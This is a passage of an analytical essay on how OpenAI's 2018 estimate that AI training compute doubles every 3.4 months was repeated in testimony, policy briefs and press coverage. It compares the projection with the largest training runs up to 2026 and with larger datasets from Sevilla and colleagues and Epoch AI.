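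The case for academic funding does not depend on the 3.4-month figure. When compute grows at about the rate of Moore's law, falling prices roughly offset the growth, and a university with a fixed budget can keep up. Epoch AI's slower rate of 4.4-fold a year is still much faster than the fall in prices. With the price declines that Carey used, the cost of a leading training run would rise about 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold a year, and few academic budgets could keep pace for long.

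## 2018 to 2022: how the figure spread through testimony, policy reports and the press

On 26 June 2018, about six weeks after OpenAI published its estimate, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer, testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee. He used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than most people expected.

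### Brockman's forecast

Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, started from the same three foundations as OpenAI's analysis: algorithms, data and compute. He wrote that new systems needed less labelled data because they could learn from unlabelled text or use compute to generate their own examples, for instance by simulating a robot. He also wrote that compute was doubling every 3.5 months. He concluded that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks", which left algorithms as the main uncertainty.

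Brockman kept OpenAI's phrase "largest AI training runs" but gave neither the number of systems nor the margin of error. He also made the forecast firmer. OpenAI had only warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon, while Brockman wrote, "We expect this trend to continue." As evidence, he cited more than 45 hardware start-ups that OpenAI was tracking, most of which did not need a scientific breakthrough. He then forecast "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years", a weaker claim, since compute could grow substantially and still fall far short of the trend.

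He went further when he spoke. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five years on proven hardware. He compared it to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, then, five years later, 100 million years. The 800 years represents the 300,000-fold rise, since 300,000 days is about 820 years. Reaching 100 million years takes a further 125,000-fold rise, which requires a doubling every 3.5 months until mid-2023. His comparison therefore implied that growth would continue at the full rate. Carey soon objected that only a government could pay for that.

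Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, had just told the members that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, if at all. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked Brockman whether the GAO was missing something. Brockman said he didn't know its report well enough to comment, but that much of the debate rested on emotion or intuition, and that compute was growing at a rate nobody had seen before. He described the growth as "about ten orders of magnitude", of which five and a half had occurred by 2018 and the rest depended on the forecast. He concluded only that nobody could rule out general AI, and that "we're in a fog" for as long as the growth lasted.

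Persons agreed that computing power was growing exponentially, but he had doubts about the complexity of the problems and about imitating human intelligence when nobody had properly defined it. He and Brockman disagreed about what more compute would achieve, which OpenAI's data could not settle. Later in the hearing, Representative Elizabeth Esty said the advances Brockman described made Moore's law "look puny in comparison".

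Brockman also cited the study as an example of the measurement he wanted governments to support. A small study by one company is a reasonable argument for collecting more data, but a weak basis for a five-year forecast.

### Clark's version a year later

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified to the full committee exactly a year after Brockman. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) gives the 300,000-fold rise and the 12-fold comparison with Moore's law, but no doubling time. Clark described the study as a review of AI research papers from "the last few years" and of the total computational resources behind the systems in them. His description omits the word "largest" and sounds like a broad survey, though the study covered fifteen selected systems. He also placed the rise in "the past six years", although the newest system in the sample was already eighteen months old.

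Unlike Brockman, Clark cautioned that the growth implied heavy spending, so economic or research forces could alter the long-term trend.

Clark concluded that AI might progress faster than people's intuitions suggested, because people are bad at imagining a 300,000-fold increase. Garfinkel had already argued that the same number could be a reason to expect slower progress. Clark also concluded that the technical weaknesses of AI systems would grow along with the compute put into them, unless algorithms and the governance of developers improved. That second conclusion does not depend on any particular growth rate. Clark asked the government to fund something like a weather forecasting service for AI, and to give universities new money for AI research.

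### The AI Index and its readers

The estimate reached a much wider audience in December 2019 through the AI Index, a Stanford project that publishes yearly data on AI. OpenAI had helped to develop the Index and Clark sat on its steering committee, so it was not an independent check on the estimate.

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* covers the estimate fairly carefully in its chapter on technical performance. It refers to the largest training runs and to "selected results", and explains both estimation methods, including the assumed 33% utilisation. It omits the number of systems, the margin of error and OpenAI's uncertainty about the future. It also credits OpenAI with identifying a "structural break" in 2012. Statisticians use that term for a change in a trend and normally test for one, but OpenAI had reported no test.

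The report's highlights give a much shorter version: "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." The sentence doesn't specify whose compute, and its tense implies that the doubling was still going on two years after the last system on the chart.

The estimate spread in its short form. The OECD's AI policy website carried it in a copy of the AI Index introduction. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quoted it in *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, under a heading about outpacing Moore's law. The trade magazine Security Solutions Today attributed the finding to Stanford in *Stanford University Finds That AI Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2019) and described it as being about the "speed" of AI.

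Wladawsky-Berger (2020), summarising the AI Index report on a technology blog, wrote that "AI performance" had doubled every 3.4 months and advanced more than 300,000-fold. This confuses computing power, an input, with results, which can grow at a very different rate. According to Clark's testimony, the best image-recognition systems put the correct label among their five guesses about 72% of the time in 2010 and more than 97% in 2017, so their errors fell roughly tenfold. The AI Index had made the mistake easy by opening its highlight with the statement that before 2012 "AI results" had closely tracked Moore's law.

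### "Seven times faster"

*MIT Technology Review* had covered the addendum a month before the AI Index came out. Hao's headline announced that the computing power needed to train AI was "rising seven times faster than ever before". The seven comes from dividing the two doubling times:

24 months / 3.4 months ≈ 7.1

The factor of seven correctly compares how many doublings fit into the same period. In yearly terms, compute grows 11.5 times at the faster rate and 1.4 times at the slower one. "Than ever before" is harder to defend, because the two-year doubling time is an average over half a century. Using the 15-month doubling time fitted to Epoch AI's systems from 1987 to 2009 would reduce the factor to about four. The article also misstates the comparison by describing today's doubling time as more than seven times the previous rate, when it is about a seventh as long.

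Hao kept the restriction to the largest models but left out the sample size, and dated the 300,000-fold rise to "the last seven years". The article also included OpenAI's chart on a linear scale, to make the increase easier to see. On that scale Google's translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, is about 4% as high as AlphaGo Zero, and every earlier system is almost on the axis, so the chart appears to show a sudden jump at the end, mostly due to the Go programs.

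The first reports in 2018 were more varied. Synced gave AlexNet's compute as 0.0058 "petaflops per day", which wrongly divides by time instead of multiplying by it. AI Impacts kept OpenAI's description of the sample and was more open than most later users about relying on a single source, saying it had neither verified the calculations nor looked for other reports.

### Energy use and unequal access

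Researchers concerned about the cost of AI also used the estimate. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) argued that deep learning had a surprisingly large carbon footprint and was becoming too expensive for many academics and students, especially in emerging economies. It proposed that researchers judge new methods on efficiency as well as accuracy, and publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model.

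The abstract of "Green AI" describes the 300,000-fold rise as an estimate and dates it to 2012 to 2018, but applies it to "the computations required for deep learning research". OpenAI had measured only some of the largest projects. "Required" is also misleading, since the compute needed to match AlexNet was falling over the same period. The paper's proposal that researchers report a model's price tag does not depend on the figure, because a price tag would be useful at any growth rate.

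Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used OpenAI's two eras to explain why universities were falling behind large firms. They wrote that before 2012 every researcher used the same general-purpose hardware. Afterwards, by their account, compute use doubled every 3.4 months and firms such as Google and Facebook invested in specialised machines. They attribute the division into two eras to "computer scientists", which makes one company's analysis sound like a consensus. Their claim about the earlier era is also oversimplified, as Moravec's history of AI researchers' computers shows.

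The estimate covered only the largest training runs, which would have helped the argument about unequal access, because access becomes unequal when the leading projects grow much faster than everyone else's.

The table shows how eight passages from these years describe the estimate. None of them gives the number of systems.

| Source | Date | What grew | Period | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
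| Brockman | June 2018 | Largest training runs | Past six years | None |
| Clark | June 2019 | Resources for developing AI systems | Past six years | Other forces could alter the trend |
| Schwartz and colleagues | July 2019 | Deep learning research | 2012 to 2018 | An estimate |
| Hao | November 2019 | Largest models | Since 2012 | Chart lacks some recent models |
| AI Index, main text | December 2019 | Largest training runs | Since 2012 | Selected results, assumed utilisation |
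| AI Index, highlights | December 2019 | Compute | After 2012 | None |
| Wladawsky-Berger | March 2020 | AI performance | After 2012 | None |
| Ahmed and Wahed | October 2020 | Compute use | Since 2012 | None |

### The CSET brief: extending the line until it breaks

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the trend to argue the opposite of Brockman's case. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), an issue brief with the same title as OpenAI's analysis, extended the 3.4-month line to show that it could not last.

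They priced compute at what Google charged for its TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at full speed. That makes GPT-3's training run, at roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate, but chose low prices so as not to exaggerate the problem. On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. After that, the cost overtakes some very large projects:

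| The largest run would cost as much as | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme (about $450 billion today) | October 2024 |
| US GDP, if compute prices stay constant | June 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubles every four years | November 2026 |
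| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubles every two years | May 2027 |

The Apollo figure is based on the assumption that the programme took 2.2% of GDP a year, more than four times the share Carey gave for NASA at its height. Using Carey's percentage would make the date about seven months earlier.

The line rises so steeply that even a sudden tenfold fall in chip prices would postpone each date by only about 11 months. Lohn and Musser doubted that prices would fall much. They found that cloud prices for graphics chips had been flat for several years, and that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor at the same numerical precision. Manufacturers had gained speed mainly by using less precise arithmetic, but performance suffers if precision is reduced too far.

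The supply of chips gave an even earlier limit. From Nvidia's sales, Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for training and running models, went into data centres each year. They assumed that each lasted three years and sustained 163 trillion operations per second. Using every chip for its whole life would therefore provide:

35 million × 3 × 0.000163 × 10^3 × 1,095 days ≈ 19 billion petaflop/s-days

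The trend line reaches that amount at the end of 2025. A single model would then need every accelerator in every data centre for three years, so its training would have had to start at the end of 2022.

The estimate of 35 million chips is probably much too high. Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres took 37% of Nvidia's chips because they provided 37% of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost more than most others. They acknowledged this, and calculated that ten times as many chips would delay the limit only to December 2026. If the true number were a tenth of their estimate, the limit would come earlier, at about the beginning of 2025.

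Lohn and Musser also thought that managing the traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and one that more money and chips could not remove. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, so engineers had to divide both the layers and the calculations within each layer among many chips. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 graphics chips. The chips had to exchange results during training, and at large scales this took up a significant share of the time.

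### How much the projection proves

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and thought it might already have broken. Their figures strongly suggest that it had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that their trend line predicted for its release date. A trillion-parameter model would have needed about 42,000 petaflop/s-days, by its developers' estimate, and would have been a year behind the line if it had been released in October 2021.

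Yet they also write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". This is inconsistent with their own estimate that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which over nearly eight years is a doubling every 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 140 million.

Their line may also be too low. A line that passed through AlphaGo Zero and rose at the same rate would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, fifty times higher than theirs. Every date in the table would then come about 19 months sooner. This makes the individual dates unreliable but strengthens the main conclusion. The trend could not have lasted to the end of the decade under any reasonable choice of prices, chip numbers or starting point.

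Lohn and Musser inferred that progress would depend increasingly on better algorithms, better hardware and models built for particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had probably cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. They therefore advised the US government to concentrate on attracting and training researchers, including through more H-1B visas for skilled workers, rather than simply outspending rivals on compute. They wanted the National AI Research Resource, a planned shared facility for researchers, to teach technical skills as well as supply computing power. They also wanted companies to let vetted outsiders study the largest models, where security allowed.

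Growth in training compute can fall below 11.5 times a year without compute becoming much less important. Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown rather than a sudden stop, but their projection could not show how large the slowdown would be. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models now doubles every 5.2 months, which is still fivefold growth a year. That weakens the case for turning away from compute. The recommendations on training and access hold up better, because researchers with small budgets need both whether the largest runs grow fivefold or elevenfold a year.

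Lohn and Musser also put the concern about energy into proportion, citing an estimate that training GPT-3 released 552 tons of carbon dioxide, as much as 460 passengers flying round trip between San Francisco and New York. About six times that many people flew between the two cities every day in 2020. If the trend had continued, emissions would have become enormous, but so would the cost of training.

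### Later uses

The claim that the trend had lasted until GPT-3 soon appeared elsewhere. *Intelligent Computing* (2022), a survey of the field, closely matches Lohn and Musser's account, including the 3.4-month doubling from AlexNet to GPT-3, but it puts the largest model of 2020 at six million times AlexNet's compute instead of 600,000. Even the larger figure is far below the 140-million-fold increase that the doubling time implies.

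*From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) gave 3.4 months as the doubling time for "each new AI model" over the past decade. It attributed the growth partly to the discovery of a mathematical relationship between a language model's size and its performance. OpenAI published its equations for this relationship in 2020, more than two years after the last system on its chart, so they can't explain the growth OpenAI had measured.

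The same paper puts the doubling time since 2020 at two months, which would mean 64-fold growth a year. At that rate from GPT-3 onward, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^29 FLOP by October 2023, over 20,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

By then other authors had moved to slower rates. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) makes much the same case about universities as Ahmed and Wahed, but uses a six-month doubling time from Sevilla and colleagues. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also gives a doubling time of about six months for the average model. It illustrates this growth with a ten-billion-fold rise between 2010 and 2023, but doubling every six months for thirteen years gives only about a 67-million-fold rise. The larger figure comes from comparing the average model of 2010 with the largest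 publicly documented model of 2023, so it includes the gap between average and largest models as well as growth over time.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) uses a doubling time of roughly five months for notable models. Its stronger evidence on access is that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

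## 2018 to 2026: the largest training runs against the projected line

In 2021, almost three years after OpenAI published its analysis, Alex Lyzhov added his own estimates for the largest experiments since 2018 to OpenAI's chart. The record compute for a single run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. OpenAI's rate predicts 10.6 doublings in three years (36 months divided by 3.4).

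The record for the largest training run on OpenAI's chart stopped rising with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, seven months before OpenAI published the trend. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended later, around the time of publication.

Lyzhov estimated that a run would need roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 to get back on the line. GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million, and chips had not improved much since, so the larger run would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. The factor of 100 depends heavily on where the line starts. A line drawn from AlphaGo Zero reaches about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP by April 2021, or 2,400 times GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero was about ten times above the fitted trend, so using the trend instead gives about 240 times GPT-3. The lower line in the CSET brief gives about 40 times. Lyzhov's figure is therefore fairly cautious.

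Most of Lyzhov's estimates use the chip-time method with OpenAI's usual 33% utilisation. He puts Meena, a Google chatbot, at 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and slightly less than Lyzhov's own. He puts BigGAN, an image generator, at only 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

His figures for GShard, a pair of Google translation models from 2020, contain a slip. For the more expensive model, he multiplied 235.5 years of processor-core time by the speed of the hardware:

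235.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 0.25 × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

He printed 2.6 × 10^22, and the figure for the other model is also ten times too low. The correction moves the larger GShard run from well below AlphaGo Zero to slightly above it. It doesn't affect his conclusion, because GPT-3 is still larger.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

A reader pointed out that an earlier calculation had given a far higher figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and had suggested that the trend was roughly on track. The two calculations used these inputs:

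| | Earlier calculation | Lyzhov |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 600 | 12 |
| Days of training | 14 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 33% |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The estimates differ mainly in the number of agents they assume were training. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a "league", in which many versions of the program played each other. In its first announcement, DeepMind said the league ran for 14 days, with 16 TPUs for each agent. The earlier calculation assumed that all 600 versions had trained for the full 14 days, which Lyzhov thought was a misreading. DeepMind added new versions by branching from old ones, and the new ones soon became much stronger, so the old ones had evidently stopped learning and stayed in the league only as opponents.

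He took his own inputs from DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which describes a bigger experiment with twelve agents in training at any time. Three were the main players, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses in those three or in the rest of the league. DeepMind gave each agent 32 TPUs for 44 days.

Another comment then lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, on the grounds that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips each. The passage quoted from the paper gives only a number of "tensor processing units", which could mean chips or boards, so the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of about three.

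DeepMind announced AlphaStar in January 2019, 15 months after AlphaGo Zero. The highest estimate of AlphaStar's training compute, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is 40 times the lowest, 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the highest is right, the record had risen 15-fold since AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.9 months, which is close to OpenAI's 3.4. AlphaStar did not set a record if the lowest is right, so whether OpenAI's trend seems to have continued after AlphaGo Zero depends on which estimate is used.

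Lyzhov's reading is much more plausible because it is based on a fuller description of the training. The question about chips and boards matters less. When the *Nature* paper came out in October 2019, the projected line from AlphaGo Zero had reached 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 100 times Lyzhov's figure and 350 times the corrected one.

### Whether GPT-3 was larger than AlphaGo Zero

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. Sources differ on which used more compute, almost entirely because their estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ.

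GPT-3's total is easy to check. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, and a forward pass takes one multiply-add pair per token for each of its 175 billion parameters. With the usual factors of 2 and 3, that gives:

175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which matches the usual figure. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero range more widely:

| Basis for AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | GPT-3 as a multiple |
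|---|---|---|
| Carey, probably from OpenAI | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.0 |
| Lyzhov | About 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| Rough count of the self-play games | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Apparently above GPT-3 | Below 1 |

The last row is inferred from the data set that Sevilla and colleagues used, in which AlphaGo Zero held the record until August 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared. Their estimate for AlphaGo Zero must therefore be higher than their estimate for GPT-3. Epoch AI, which grew out of the same work, later described GPT-3 as the largest model at the start of the decade, but by then it was excluding AlphaGo Zero from its preferred trend for frontier models.

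All of these values for AlphaGo Zero are compatible with Carey's figure and OpenAI's margin of a factor of two to three, so nobody can say with confidence which run was larger. The uncertainty hardly matters for testing the trend, because at OpenAI's rate compute would have doubled about nine times in 31 months, growing almost 600-fold, whereas it actually doubled about once at most.

### The line carried to December 2026

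A projection at OpenAI's rate, starting from Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, is:

projected compute = 1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(months since October 2017 / 3.4)

The table compares this with some of the largest runs since. Epoch AI supplies the estimates for GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a separate summary from September 2026, Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lists it as the largest known training run.

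| Largest run | Date | Estimated FLOP | Projected FLOP | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 300 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^28 | 4,200 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 11,000 times |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^30 | 22,000 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 50,000 times |
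| Still Grok 4 | December 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^32 | 1.6 million times |

From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record doubled about every 8 months.

Estimates for recent models are uncertain because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI classes its Grok-3 figure as high-precision but its GPT-4 figure as low-precision. For some other models, it infers compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. These uncertainties are too small to matter when the largest runs differ from the projected line by a factor of thousands.

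A more serious doubt is whether Grok 4 is still the largest. Greg Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Calculating the total compute would also require the length of the run and the chips' utilisation, but a run on that scale could well have passed Grok 4. Companies may also have trained larger models that they haven't released.

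The size of existing data centres limits how much difference this could make. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total. The projection for December 2026 would still be more than 150,000 times too high, and a training run of that size would take Colossus 2 over 40,000 years.

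### A high starting point

AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run, so any projection that starts from it starts too high. Starting from the fitted trend instead would lower every projected value in the table by a factor of about ten. AlphaGo Zero's size would account for much of the standstill before GPT-3, when the rest of the field was catching up with it.

A lower starting point can't explain what happened later, because the projected line rises tenfold every 11 months and would soon make up the difference. For Grok 4 to fall on the line, AlphaGo Zero would need to have used only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, six times as much as AlexNet.

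If the projection starts at GPT-3 instead of AlphaGo Zero, it is still 14 times too high by the release of GPT-4 and about 170 times too high by Grok 4. Epoch AI also started from GPT-3 but assumed growth of four or five times a year. It projected between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date, close to its estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 itself. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the original projection's gap at Grok 4 had opened before GPT-3 appeared, and slower growth produced the rest. The high starting point can explain part of the gap that opened before GPT-3, but none of what opened afterward.

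### The end of easy growth, and the need for dedicated clusters

Epoch AI suggests that from 2010 to 2018 there was a "compute overhang", meaning that experiments were small compared with what the available hardware allowed. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more existing chips. Going much beyond 10^22 FLOP required better hardware and large purpose-built clusters, so growth slowed. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and it places the slowdown somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

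OpenAI's own data fits the account quite well. Of the thirteen systems on its chart with usable values, only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used more than 10^22 FLOP. Both did so through self-play, which is unusually easy to spread across many chips because the games can be played separately. Language model training has no separate games to distribute, and its chips have to exchange results throughout. The Go programs could therefore pass the barrier in 2017 without the different kind of machine that language models needed to pass it.

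The number of chips used in the largest training runs grew much faster in the early years. AlexNet used two graphics cards in 2012, and AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips five years later, 2,500 times as many. OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips came about nine years after that, with roughly 20 times as many chips as AlphaZero. The comparison is crude because the chips differ greatly in speed, but no laboratory could have repeated the first increase, which would have required more than 12 million chips for one model.

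This is probably the best single explanation for why growth slowed when it did. It also makes the 3.4-month figure less surprising, since training runs can grow very fast for a few years while a field goes from having spare hardware to using all of it.

### Cost

Forecasters had expected cost to slow the growth of the largest training runs, and in recent years it is clearly part of the reason they have fallen below the projected line. Epoch AI estimates that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. If compute had grown 11.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would therefore have risen 7.7-fold a year. Starting from the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent on GPT-4, a single run would have cost about $200 billion by December 2026, which was Carey's ceiling for the US government. Actual training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year,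 according to Epoch AI.

Cost is a less convincing explanation for the pause after 2017. On Carey's figures, a run that kept up with the trend would have cost more than $200 million by the time GPT-3 appeared. Google or Microsoft could have afforded that, but they lacked a good reason to spend it. One commenter on Lyzhov's analysis argued that research budgets are finite and that a very large model has to either earn revenue or test something that only a larger model can show. In 2019 there was little evidence that a model hundreds of times larger would do either.

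Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, makes a related argument about diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's results for computer programming, Lohn estimated that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of a set of problems, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. Users had already reached 94.4% by adapting GPT-4. Lohn also calculated that spending 100 times as much on training produces a model about 10 times as expensive to run.

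The programming results understate the returns from more spending because pass rates cannot exceed 100%. Each tenfold increase in spending eliminates about a quarter of the remaining failures.

Lohn also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The next gap was shorter, as GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 880 days after GPT-4. Lohn was right that the growth of the 2010s was unlikely to resume. But diminishing returns only slowed growth and didn't come close to stopping it, since Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is a doubling every six months.

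Another suggestion in the comments on Lyzhov's post was that disruptions to supply and demand had held back the largest runs, perhaps temporarily. Growth did pick up after GPT-3, which is some support for this. But after a temporary disruption, the largest runs should have started catching up with the projected line, and instead they have fallen further behind it at every date in the table.

### Compute that goes elsewhere

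Since 2024 some laboratories have had another reason not to make each final run as large as possible. Language models are first pre-trained to predict text, then post-trained to follow instructions and work through problems. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI prioritized post-training because extra compute brought better returns there. It could not yet expand post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5's whole run, and combining the extra post-training with a pre-trained model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too much of the compute needed for experiments.

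Yet OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of this kind of spending goes to testing training methods before a long run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic on the value of getting the algorithm right before making such a large bet. The article also reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which is a reason for caution about size alone.

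This shift came much too late to have caused the slowdown around 2018, but it affects how to read the last rows of the table. The largest known run grew by less than 10% between Grok-3 and Grok 4, well within the error of the estimates, and Epoch AI had identified nothing larger by September 2026. Over the 19 months from Grok-3 to September 2026, the old trend would have produced an almost 50-fold increase. Some of the flatness is due to secrecy, and some is due to laboratories using new chips for experiments and to run models for users.

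## 2022 to 2026: what larger datasets found

The largest training runs later fell far below OpenAI's trend line. The 3.4-month figure may have been wrong from the start, or right for 2012 to 2017 and wrong afterwards, and OpenAI's fifteen systems are too few to tell which. In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues published a data set of 123 systems and used it to make their own estimate for the period OpenAI had studied.

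### The 123 systems

Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the best existing work. It also needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. The researchers relied on their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations. Unlike OpenAI, they didn't require a system to have used a lot of compute for its time.

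Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it. They often assumed that graphics chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, while OpenAI usually assumed 33%, so the same hardware and training time would give less than a third of OpenAI's total. Using a lower rate for every model doesn't change the growth trend, but keeping that rate fixed over time may understate growth slightly, since Epoch AI later found that the share of peak speed achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models for which it had estimates.

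The researchers calculated their intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples from the data, each the same size as the original dataset, with some systems appearing more than once and others not at all. They multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for measurement error, then fitted a line to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

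Across 91 systems from 2012 to 2022, training compute had an estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. That is growth of about 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 at OpenAI's rate. In their summary of the paper, the researchers wrote that earlier analyses based on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. That factor is roughly right for the doubling time but badly understates the effect on a forecast, since OpenAI's rate produces about 140 times as much growth over five years.

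### The same years with twice as many systems

Most of the difference between the 5.7-month and 3.4-month doubling times comes from the years covered. Sevilla and colleagues repeated their fit for the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero. They also separated large-scale systems, which used exceptionally high compute for their time, from ordinary-scale ones.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
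|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Ordinary-scale | September 2012 to December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Ordinary-scale | December 2017 to February 2022 | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Large-scale | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
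| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |

In the paper's text, OpenAI's period ends in December 2018. This section instead uses the dates in the paper's table, which match AlphaZero's first appearance in December 2017.

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is well within the interval for the 31 systems. When OpenAI's estimate and the ten-year estimate cover the same years, the gap between them shrinks by about four-fifths, measured in orders of magnitude per year. The rest comes from the choice of systems and the compute estimates.

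This is the best evidence that OpenAI described its own period fairly well, but the agreement is only partly independent because the larger sample shares OpenAI's estimation methods and several of its systems. The interval also includes 5.7 months, so 31 systems aren't enough to show that compute grew faster between 2012 and 2017 than over the whole decade.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. The first is that training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. OpenAI would then have measured the faster period, and the ten-year estimate would average the two.

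In the second, a few companies began much larger projects in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These formed a separate trend about a hundred times above the ordinary one, which continued at the same rate. The early systems in OpenAI's dataset came from the ordinary group and the last ones mostly from the large-scale group, so OpenAI's line was steeper than the ordinary trend.

The researchers preferred the second explanation for two reasons. It better fitted what happened after 2017, since Lyzhov had shown that the single fast trend did not continue. They also thought a sharp break in funding explained the large projects, and cited an estimate of $12 million for AlphaStar as an example.

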